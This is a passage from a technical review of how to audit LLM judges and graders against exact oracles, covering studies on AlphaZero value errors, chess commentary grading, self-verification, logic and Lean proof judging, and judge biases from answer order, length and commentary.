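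Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, compared an AlphaZero program's value predictions with the exact value of every legal position in tic-tac-toe. The program played optimally against a perfect opponent, but some of its value predictions were confidently wrong. Values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so the largest possible squared error is 4. In about 4% of positions the squared error exceeded 3, which means the network strongly predicted a loss in a won position or the reverse. In some of these positions, its policy picked the winning move while its value predicted a loss.

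This is possible because AlphaZero's training rewards accurate moves and accurate values separately, without requiring the two to agree. The value errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Search can compensate for such errors by looking ahead to the end of the game. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that includes the same study, reports that the program played considerably worse without search.

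To find similar errors in Connect Four, Grupen and colleagues forced the program to make the moves it rated least promising. Over 100,000 games, they found 52,768 endgame positions with a squared error above 1. This count is not an error rate, because they were deliberately looking for errors. But it suggests that a grader tested only on positions from good play may misjudge a weak agent, whose blunders can lead to positions unlike those in the test.

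Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, had found a more severe failure in Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation gives the value of any position. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of ones. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11. Both columns have two ones, so the player to move loses. If the last heap had 2 counters instead of 3, the player to move would win.

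A single counter can thus reverse the value of a position, so learning only part of the pattern doesn't help a network predict the winner. Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards of different sizes. The value network identified the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, no better than guessing. The seven-heap program still improved for a time against its own earlier versions.

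Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an *expert* if it plays correctly from every position that can arise. One of their examples starts with a heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two. After that, every move removes one heap, so neither player can make a mistake. A program can become a champion at this game by learning one move, even if its evaluations of later positions are no better than guesses.

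These failures come from learning, since a neural network can represent perfect play in at least some games. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) constructed a network without training for a small version of Connect Four with four columns, five rows and three in a row to win. The network achieves the exact minimax value from all 104,399 unfinished positions, however the opponent replies.

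### Exact tests in Connect Four and Chomp

In July 2026, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers in full-size Connect Four and in Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. The player who must take the top-left square loses. The tests cover the moves the programs chose after searching, so they measure the value output only indirectly.

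In 60 games of Connect Four against itself, the standard program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every game. On average, the first mistake came on the first or second move. On 56 positions reached by random play, the program matched the solver 59% of the time. The solver's scores also depend on speed, so a slower win counts as a mistake, and the mistake counts overstate how often the program's moves worsened the outcome.

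On square Chomp boards, the program made the right move on every winning turn in the sample games. This is a weak test, because square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the row onto the column, or the reverse. No such shortcut works on non-square boards. There, the program matched the solver on 61% of labelled moves on a 9×10 board and 47% on a 10×11 board.

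The experimenters then added the solver's best moves as an extra training target. This raised agreement with the solver in Connect Four from 78.5% to 84.9% in full games, and from 59% to 77% in random positions. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the new program played all 60 games without a mistake, but matched the solver in only 29 of 35 random positions. Testing it only from the usual starting position would have made its play look perfect.

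The study also suggests why a value network can learn the wrong evaluations. AlphaZero labels every position in a game by who won, even if the winner was losing at the time and the opponent later blundered. In the standard program's Connect Four games, the player to move was losing in 814 positions according to the solver, but won from 117 of them. Grading those positions by the game result would give a false acceptance rate of 14%. The rate was 17% for the program with the extra training target, so better move choices did not remove the problem. Developers face the same risk when they label every step of an agent's successful run as correct, because the agent may have succeeded despite a bad step.

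### Language models judging chess positions

Published tests of language models on chess mostly use engines instead of tablebases, so their labels are strong estimates rather than proven values. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that this is acceptable because language models often misunderstand the board or the rules, and an engine is precise enough to detect such errors. That argument is reasonable for large errors, such as losing a queen, but less so for small differences between two good moves.

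*Hallucinations on the Board* gives an example of a language model that knew too little about chess to grade commentary on it. The model gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent explanation in which two of the three main claims were false. A program can check some claims of this kind from the board. For example, a commentator might falsely say that a queen attacks a bishop.

The study's own evaluation method splits commentary into separate claims, which GPT-5.4 checks with chess tools, including an engine. By this measure, 22.0% of the detailed claims in GPT-5.4's own commentary were wrong when it wrote without tools, and 9.2% were wrong when it could use them. The best model without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was wrong on 10.0%. The experimenters also concluded that models without an engine could not reliably tell sound moves from mistakes. An audit of a judge with access to an engine therefore can't replace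 an audit of the same model working alone, or vice versa.

Auditors can also catch some errors without knowing a position's value. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to evaluate chess positions before and after changes that should not affect who is winning. For example, rotating a position with no pawns or castling rights by 180 degrees does not change its value. If a model gives the two versions very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

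All six models failed this test. Even the most consistent one scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs. The models often called the rotated positions illegal, although all of them were legal. In 223 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were only approximately equivalent. Hu and colleagues kept these pairs only if the Stockfish engine's evaluations differed by less than a pawn, a difference far too small to explain the models' failures. The models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

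Refusals and extreme scores made some averages misleading. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 rotated pairs had two ordinary numerical scores, and an average over those pairs left out most of the failures. A consistency test also can't show that a grader is accurate, because a grader that called every position equal would pass.

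## Results from puzzles, formal logic and machine-checked proofs

Board games test a grader on one move at a time, but agents more often submit a complete answer or a chain of reasoning. With puzzles and proofs, an auditor can check both exactly. In these domains, graders have tended to accept mistakes like the ones they make themselves and steps that sound right but lack a premise.

### Sudoku, 3SAT and matrix multiplication

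Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions from nine benchmarks and judge one another's answers. Six of the benchmarks are existing sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. A program generated the other three, with 1,000 problems each:

- **Sudoku:** a 9×9 grid with 12 empty cells.
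- **3SAT:** a list of up to eight conditions such as "a or not b or d". The model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition holds.
- **Matrix multiplication:** the product of two 4×4 matrices of whole numbers from −5 to 5.

A rule checker labelled the sudoku and 3SAT answers. The judge received the problem and the answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

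Lu and colleagues wanted to know how much such a judge helps when a system generates answers until the judge accepts one. If the system can keep trying indefinitely, the share of final answers that are right equals the precision of the judge's acceptances. Their measure, the verifier gain used earlier, is that precision minus the solver's accuracy, $\pi$. If $q$ is again the share of answers the judge accepts, then

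$$\text{gain} = \frac{\pi a}{q} - \pi = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,J}{q}.$$

The gain rises with the Youden index, but it cannot exceed $1-\pi$, the share of answers the solver gets wrong. A judge's gain can therefore fall even as its accuracy improves. Suppose a weak model solves half the problems and then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 75% of the time, and its gain is 23 percentage points. A stronger model solves 85% of the problems and accepts 98% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 89% of the time, but its gain is only 5 points.

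Lu and colleagues tested the measure by running the procedure itself with 144 solver-judge pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gain tracked the real improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Sudoku, 3SAT and two mathematics benchmarks were among the tasks with the largest gains, but matrix multiplication was not. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how much easier a solution is to check than to find. The difference is large for sudoku and 3SAT, but checking a matrix product by hand takes about as much work as computing it.

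That argument applies to large puzzles, but these were small. In the paper's sample 3SAT problem, all six conditions contain the variable d, so making d true solves it. Filling 12 sudoku cells may take less work than checking all 27 rows, columns and boxes. A simpler explanation is that a judge can reject a sudoku answer once it finds one repeated digit, but has to recompute a matrix entry to see that it is wrong. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a judge's error rates on sudoku will hold for tasks where checking means redoing the work.

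### Strong models and their own mistakes

Lu and colleagues compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family (such as Qwen3), and those of other families. This comparison covered the 21 models that had received further training after the initial *base* stage. Models that could solve more problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Gains were therefore smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged other families.

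Training had a similar effect. The trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 solved more problems than the base versions, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. They became more useful as judges of other model families.

One explanation is that strong models already check their work while solving and remove the mistakes they can recognise, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues searched the models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

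Another explanation is that judges favour answers that resemble their own. Lu and colleagues used a separate model to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then measured how similar two models' solutions were on average. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, both within families (24 pairs of models) and across them (108 pairs). Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

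Neither result rules out a third explanation, that the mistakes differ in difficulty. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where it is also likely to judge badly. When it judges other families, it sees many mistakes that weaker models made on easy problems. Two strong models may also write similar solutions and fail on the same hard problems, which would produce the correlation with similarity even if neither favoured familiar answers. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the judge equally difficult mistakes from its own family and from others.

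Lu and colleagues also discarded answers that didn't end in the required format. Some of these answers probably hit the 8,192-token limit, so the hardest problems may be underrepresented.

Whichever explanation is right, if a grader will mark work by models from its own family, the audit set needs to include wrong answers from that family, because a false acceptance rate measured on other models' mistakes may be too low.

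### Missing premises in logical proofs

A solver can reach the right answer to a puzzle through bad reasoning. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges notice faulty steps, using 900 logic problems built with the help of Prover9, a program that searches for a proof that a conclusion follows from given premises.

Their generator starts from the conclusion and works backwards. It picks one of seven basic forms of argument, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", and adds the premises that the form requires. It repeats this for the new premises, then returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another proof of it. Each new premise gets a fresh symbol, which prevents unplanned proofs. A language model then turns the symbols into a story, for example about a research team studying drought-resistant wheat. Prover9 confirms that every step follows and that the premises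 don't contradict each other.

Because each problem has between 2 and 19 valid proofs, Wu and colleagues didn't use a single answer key. They had a language model translate each step of a solver's proof into Prover9's notation. Prover9 then tested whether the step followed from the premises it cited, and whether the conclusion followed from all the cited premises together. They compared this checker with ordinary LLM judges by measuring how often each agreed with human experts:

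| Grader | Given the reference proofs? | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | Yes | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| The same model with extended reasoning | Yes | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Yes | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Prover9, with Gemini 2.5 Flash translating | No | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Prover9, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating | No | 98.8% | 95.2% |

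DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp appears in the table as both a judge and a translator. Its agreement on whole proofs rose from 71% as a judge to 95% as a translator, with Prover9 handling the logic, even though it no longer had the reference proofs.

The experts appear to have been four graduate students among the paper's co-authors. The paper doesn't report how many proofs they marked, or how many of the disagreements were false acceptances and how many were false rejections, but it describes an example of each kind.

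The false acceptance comes from a problem whose fifth rule is that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". The model QwQ-32B established "operational" in its first step. In its second step, it concluded "controlled" from that result and the given fact "dispensers", without citing the fifth rule. Without that rule, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises. Prover9 rejected the step, but the LLM judges accepted it. Another model's proof did cite the rule, and every grader correctly passed it.

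Wu and colleagues conclude that the judges supplied the missing rule themselves. This is a mild mistake, because the rule was in the problem, so the conclusion was true and lacked only a citation. The omission is still a fault, since the solvers were told to list every fact and rule they used, but accepting it is defensible for a judge asked only whether the reasoning is sound. A stricter test would also delete the fifth rule from the problem. The step would then have no justification, and a judge that still accepted it would be relying on a rule it had made up.

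Incomplete premises were also among the solvers' most frequent errors, so a judge that overlooks them will miss many of those errors. An agent makes the same kind of error when it approves a refund after checking the customer and the order but not the refund policy.

In the false rejection, a solver reasoned that one of two conditions must hold and that each rules out infection, so there is no infection. This reasoning is valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected the step as the judge. The step passed when Prover9 did the logic.

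*MathAdv* (2026) tested false rejection in a more extreme way, by asking four models whether pieces of Lean code would compile. All of the code compiles, but it states things that look like nonsense and are true only because of Lean's conventions, such as the value it assigns to the first element of an empty list. GPT-5.5 gave the right answer 58% of the time, and the DeepSeek models 4%. The code was designed to mislead, so these rates are weak evidence of how models judge ordinary Lean code. But together with the missing rule, they suggest that judges rely on how plausible a step looks, and so pass some invalid steps and fail some valid ones.

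### Right and wrong proofs in Lean

Lean can check whether a formal proof is correct, but it rejects a nearly finished proof and a hopeless one alike, so a model in training learns nothing from either. A reward model that recognised partial progress could help. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing models meet the more basic requirement of preferring a correct proof to an incorrect one.

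Their benchmark has 250 pairs of proofs for competition problems. Lean accepted the right proof in each pair. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to make the wrong ones in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- **Small change:** Opus altered one detail of a correct proof. For example, $a<c$ follows from $a<b$ and $b<c$, but the altered proof supplies these two facts in the wrong order.
- **Misleading comments:** Opus took a failed attempt by a theorem-proving model and added comments that explain it as if it were sound.
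- **Typical mistake:** Opus wrote a proof with a kind of error that theorem-proving models often make, such as using the wrong lemma.
- **Long proof:** Opus wrote a long and elaborate proof, and the team kept only those that Lean rejected.
- **Python code:** Opus wrote a Python program to solve the problem instead of a proof.

For the first four types, the team confirmed that Lean could read each proof but rejected it, and they filtered out trivial errors. This check didn't apply to the Python programs, which aren't Lean code. They are wrong only because the task calls for a Lean proof, and some may compute the right answer.

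Ulusan and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the first, the model scored the two proofs separately and had to give the right one the higher score. In the second, it compared the proofs directly, once in each order, and had to choose the right one both times. Random guessing would do this for 25% of pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of several models got right. Selene and CompassJudger were trained to judge, and Gödel-Prover to write Lean proofs.

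| Wrong proof | Opus 4.5, scoring separately | Opus 4.5, comparing | GPT-5.2, comparing | Selene-1-70B, comparing | CompassJudger-14B, comparing | Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 52 | 46 | 26 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| Misleading comments | 68 | 52 | 40 | 44 | 34 | 28 |
| Typical mistake | 70 | 50 | 46 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Long proof | 60 | 60 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
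| Python code | 78 | 72 | 38 | 96 | 100 | 46 |

Opus 4.5 was the best model overall, with 70.1% when scoring separately and 59.8% when comparing. Its results by type average only 65.6% and 56.0%, which suggests that the headline figures exclude about 16 of the 250 pairs because it gave no usable verdict on them. The gap is much larger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a headline score of 50.9% for separate scoring but an average of 11.2% across types. Its headline score seems to be based on only about 55 pairs.

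Most of Opus's failures under the strict rule came from sensitivity to order, so its lower figure for comparing doesn't mean that comparison was harder for it. Opus chose the right proof 85.0% of the time when that proof came first and 69.7% when it came second, an average of 77%. It chose the wrong proof in both orders in only about 5% of pairs, and changed its choice with the order in another 35%.

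The small changes are the cleanest test because they are the only type in which the wrong proof is an edited copy of the right one. In the other types, different models wrote the two proofs, so a judge might respond to their styles. Opus judged about half of the small changes correctly, although it had written them itself.

The Python pairs should have been the easiest, since telling Python from Lean takes no mathematics. The models trained as judges were nearly perfect on them, but GPT-5.2 scored only 38%. It may have given the programs credit for solving the problem. The paper includes the prompts used to create the wrong proofs but not the judging prompt, so readers can't tell whether the judges were told that only a Lean proof would count.

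CompassJudger's 2% on the long proofs is far below what guessing would produce. It must have consistently preferred the longer, wrong proof.

### Why theorem provers judged worst

Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst overall, even though they solve many of the problems in the benchmark. Most got fewer than 10% of comparisons right. Ulusan and colleagues think this is because developers reward these models for producing correct proofs, which gives them little practice at finding errors in faulty ones. Models trained to judge have learned from many examples of better and worse answers, and some of what they learned may carry over to Lean.

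The detailed results suggest that part of the problem was that some models failed to give a usable verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, gave the same answer in both orders for 98.4% of pairs and was never right. Ulusan and colleagues interpret this as the model consistently choosing the wrong proof. But a model could do that only if it could tell right proofs from wrong ones almost perfectly. It is far more likely that its output was unreadable in both orders and that the scoring program counted this as agreement on a wrong answer. Gödel-Prover-V2-8B shows the same pattern, with 85.2% agreement and 0.4% of pairs right.

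Another prover, Gödel-Prover-SFT, has a respectable headline score of 36.4% for separate scoring, but its results by type add up to 3 correct pairs out of 250, so it probably gave usable scores for only about ten pairs.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B did produce verdicts, but it nearly always chose whichever proof came first. It was right 94.9% of the time when the right proof was first and 9.8% when it was second. (Its published results by type average 23.6%, which is incompatible with its overall score of 9.4%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.)

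The Python pairs provide further evidence. They don't require a model to check a proof, yet no prover got more than 48% of them right, and two got 2% or less. Ulusan and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. A model that has learned to answer every request with Lean code may be unable to follow an instruction to choose between two proofs, regardless of what it can detect in them.

The benchmark therefore shows that these provers judge poorly when prompted in the usual way, but it is weak evidence that they can't recognise a faulty proof. An auditor could distinguish that inability from a failure to follow the instructions by reporting the number of unreadable answers and including a few pairs so easy that any model able to follow the instructions would get them right. If the model's internals are available, the auditor can also skip the written verdict and compare the probabilities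 the model assigns to the two possible answers.

### Proof quality and English proofs

Two related systems show where proofs no longer have exact labels. One grades qualities that Lean doesn't check, and the other uses Lean to check proofs that students wrote in English.

*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) examines contributions to Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. Lean accepts any correct proof, however clumsy, so volunteers review each contribution for clarity, reuse of existing results and other qualities. Caldwell collected 218 cases in which a contributor revised a proof before Mathlib accepted it. Six LLM judges, which could search the library, scored the first and final versions separately. They gave the final version the higher score in 63.5% to 80.8% of cases.

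In one case, a contributor had rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the whole proof with one line. Every judge marked the first version down in every run. In general, though, when Caldwell reran a judge on the same proofs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed.

The labels record the reviewers' preferences, so these percentages can't be read as error rates. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also helped select the cases by identifying contributions with significant revisions, which may have favoured revisions it could notice.

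In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a proof checker for an undergraduate linear algebra course. A language model splits a student's proof into claims and translates each one into Lean. Another model then tries to prove each claim, and Lean checks the result. Two researchers who knew the course marked 137 proofs from 23 study sessions, and the instructor settled disagreements. They found 56 of the proofs fully correct. The checker reported an error in 11 of these and called another 4 incomplete, so it wrongly rejected 27% of the correct proofs.

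Most of these rejections came from parts of the system other than Lean. The team had supplied the prover with lemmas for the expected solutions, so it sometimes failed on a valid but unusual approach. Students also left out details that a human reader would assume. If a student wrote $P = U\Sigma V$ without saying the letters were matrices, the translation might treat them as ordinary numbers.

Small error rates on single steps also add up. The checker wrongly failed 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. If such errors were independent, the checker would wrongly fail at least one step in 28% of correct, faithfully translated eight-step proofs. The same arithmetic applies to any grader that fails a trajectory when it judges a single step to be bad.

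The checker rarely passed a wrong proof, but its translator sometimes repaired one. The translator changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 wrong steps, often because a slip such as a missing transpose left a formula that Lean couldn't read. It kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. Guo and colleagues left these steps out of their accuracy figures because a verdict on a repaired step doesn't apply to what the student wrote. The repair resembles the gap-filling in *LogicGraph*, but it happens before the exact check begins.

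Automatic tests can catch some bad translations into formal statements. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests the statements on specific numbers and looks for any that are only trivially true, for instance because their assumptions contradict each other. These tests found errors that all of its LLM judges missed. A translation can pass them and still be wrong, for example by covering fewer cases than the original.

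An auditor who used a system like LeanSide as the oracle for proofs written in English would wrongly label many correct proofs as faulty, and a good judge would then appear too lenient. It is safer to start from proofs whose status is already known, or to have people review every proof the system rejects.

### Judges in late 2026

The best current models judge short formal claims almost perfectly. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models in November, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking them to prove that two short programs always behave alike. A proof consists of claims about matching parts of the programs, and a model could leave some claims unproved. In a separate request, the same model judged whether one of these claims, or a logical link between two claims, was true. The researchers checked its verdict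 against cvc5, an automated solver.

The models agreed with cvc5 on 98.8% of the claims. Agreement was 99.98% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 99.97% for Opus 5.5 and 96.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five. But nearly all of the claims were true, so these figures overstate how well the models detect false ones. The models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that cvc5 refuted, a false acceptance rate of 6.6%.

Even these results don't establish how often the two strongest models accept false claims, because the models made so few false claims themselves. In their first attempts at 200 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol left a false claim unproved in only 2 and Opus in 7. Testing them properly would require false claims from other sources. The labels are also exact only within certain bounds, because cvc5 treated numbers as having a fixed size and followed loops for only a limited number of repetitions.

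Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each pair of programs was equivalent. All of the pairs were, so this test measures only false rejections. GPT-6.1 Sol judged every pair equivalent. Opus did so for 99% of pairs in one of the study's two programming languages and 83% in the other, where the conditions for loops and branches work in reverse. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, fell from 91% in the first language to 66% in the second.

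A correct verdict could still rest on a false step. Opus rightly judged that two versions of a program that draws the Mandelbrot set were equivalent, but it argued that the variables x and y had the same values in both versions at the start of each pass through the main loop. This was false because one version resets them at the end of a pass and the other resets them after the next pass has begun. In a run that the researchers worked through, x was 0 in one version and 5 in the other at the start of a pass.

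The evidence on long proofs in English is less encouraging, though the labels come from people. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on marking 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers had planted errors in the solutions to match specific deductions in the marking scheme. No model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. But two experts gave the same mark, on a scale of 0 to 7, only 58% of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

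*SnapJudge* (2026) reports a small test on research mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the flaws in proofs from machine-learning papers on a scale of 0 to 10. If a rating of 5 or more counts as a rejection, the model accepted 11 of the 13 proofs that reviewers had called correct and 5 of the 17 in which they had found a flaw. The false acceptance rate was 29%, with a wide 95% interval of 13% to 53% because there were so few proofs.

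A long argument can fail even when each of its claims is true, and tests on single claims can't reveal this. In 542 of the first attempts that Wang and colleagues collected, cvc5 confirmed every claim the model had left unproved. In 32 of these, a link between claims was still false, usually because one part of the proof didn't establish what the next part needed. A grader that checked only the claims would have passed all 32. An audit of a step-checking grader should therefore include trajectories in which every step is correct by itself but one depends on something no earlier step established.

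## Separating bias from inability

A judge that accepts a losing move may have been unable to see why it loses, or may have been swayed by something irrelevant, such as confident commentary. A stronger judge or a reference answer helps with the first problem, while the auditor can address the second by removing the commentary from the prompt. An error rate alone doesn't show which problem caused the mistakes. With an oracle, the auditor can test what the judge can work out, then change one feature of the items and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

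### Having the judge solve the items first

The simplest test is to ask the judge, in a separate request, the question its verdict depends on. The invented judge from the section on error rates accepted 35 of 100 losing moves. Suppose the auditor asks it how the opponent can win after each of the 100 moves, and a solver confirms that the judge's answer is correct for 70 of them. If 26 of the 35 acceptances are among the 30 moves it couldn't solve, its false acceptance rate is 87% (26 of 30) on those moves and 13% (9 of 70) on the others. Most of its errors then come from positions that are too hard for it. The other nine need another explanation, which could be bias or carelessness.

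Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues applied this split to questions with expert-written answers in *No Free Labels* (2025). Six models answered 160 new business and finance questions and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Human annotators, who were finance professionals for the business questions, marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, with three annotations each, to create the VERDICTS dataset. Five of the models then judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The annotators' marks showed whether each judge had chosen correctly and whether it had answered the question correctly itself.

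Each judge worked without a reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the expert's. The table gives kappa with the experts for four of the judges:

| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
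| | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly. Giving the judges the expert's answer removed most of that gap, which suggests that they had mainly lacked the answer. Giving them their own answers as references did not help on these questions, because those answers were wrong.

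The source of a reference mattered less than whether it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together had a kappa of 0.69 when given expert references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers and 0.46 when given no reference. Kappa fell to 0.21 with references that people had edited to be subtly wrong. Flawed references also occur in practice, as 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

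When the judges marked single answers, GPT-4o's kappa with an expert reference was higher on questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and that mix probably explains the difference more than any real advantage on questions GPT-4o can't solve. An audit that reports $a$ and $f$ for each group avoids this problem.

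An oracle can supply a correct reference answer for every item, but an auditor should give these answers to the judge only if the judge will also have references in actual use. Otherwise the audit will make the judge look much better than it is.

The split also has limits. A judge may solve a problem when asked to, yet not work it out when grading, as happened with GPT-4 on the elementary maths problem described earlier. It may also reach the right answer by luck, so the auditor should ask for a line of play or a derivation, not just "win" or "loss". An irrelevant feature can also sway a judge on items it can't solve, so errors on those items may reflect bias too.

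### Changing one feature

To measure bias directly, the auditor keeps the correctness of the work fixed and changes one feature that should not affect the verdict. The bias is the resulting change in the acceptance rate:

$$\Delta_f = f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}}, \qquad \Delta_a = a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 200 losing Connect Four moves (30%) without commentary, and 90 of another 200 (45%) when each comes with a confident explanation of why it is strong. The effect is 15 percentage points. If the auditor assigned the moves to the two conditions at random, the 95% interval is

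$$0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{200}},$$

or 15 ± 9 points.

A paired test is usually more precise. The auditor shows the judge the same 200 moves in both conditions, in separate requests, just as a faulty run can be compared with its clean parent. Let $b$ be the number of moves that the judge accepts only with commentary and $c$ the number it accepts only without. Then

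$$\Delta_f = \frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b = 40$ and $c = 10$, the effect is again 15 points, but the interval shrinks to about ±7, because differences in difficulty between two sets of moves no longer add noise.

The auditor should run the same test on sound moves. If commentary also raises the acceptance rate for sound moves by 15 points, the judge has become more lenient, but its Youden index is unchanged. If commentary raises the acceptance rate only for losing moves, the judge has become worse at distinguishing them from sound ones.

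Combining this test with the solve-first split shows which positions the bias affects. Suppose the judge can solve the positions for half of the 200 losing moves. Commentary might increase the number of moves it accepts from 10 to 12 in that half, but from 50 to 78 in the other. The overall effect is still 15 points, but nearly all of it comes from positions the judge can't solve. Improving the judge's play would then reduce the bias too.

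An LLM judge sometimes changes its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts only changes beyond those expected by chance. Across twelve bias tests, the median judge of five from 2026 changed an average of 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, changed 8.7, so by this measure the newer judges are no less biased.

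Statistical significance is a poor threshold for calling a judge biased. Among the eight specialised judges the paper focuses on, 81 of 88 tests were significant, but only 43 showed more than five extra changes per 100 verdicts. A judge that rarely contradicts itself can reach significance with a few changes, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large an effect matters.

In eight of the ten tests with a reported direction, the median change for the 2026 judges was zero or went against the response carrying the cue. An auditor who tested only for favouritism would miss a judge that overcorrects.

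### Order, length and language

Stronger judges are less affected by the order and length of answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers with known labels. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only 12% to 15% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. Bias toward answers padded with a fixed, harmless string fell from 55% to about 13%.

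Across the eight judges, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with how often a judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since a judge that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders. But the pattern also fits the idea that judges choose by position when they can't tell which answer is better.

A judge can have almost no overall preference for one position and still give verdicts that depend heavily on the order of the answers. KC tested a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in four languages by pairing reference answers with damaged versions. The model's success rate differed by no more than nine percentage points between the two orders, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili ones. These reversals went both ways and largely cancelled out. An auditor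 therefore needs to report both the net preference for a position and the share of verdicts that change.

KC tested the effect of length by repeating sentences from the reference answer, so that the worse answer was longer. The judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 English trials (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi trials (25%), with only ten reference answers per language. The reference answers also differed between the languages, so differences in item difficulty could explain some of the gap. A solved game would give a cleaner comparison, because the auditor can show the same positions in both languages and translate only the instructions and commentary.

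KC reports no results for the matching test on agents, which uses the padded trajectory described earlier, so it remains unclear how much extra steps sway judges of agents. To measure this, an auditor could add repeated, harmless look-ups to runs in a scripted environment. The judge's instructions would have to state whether redundant steps count as a fault.

### Formatting and identical copies

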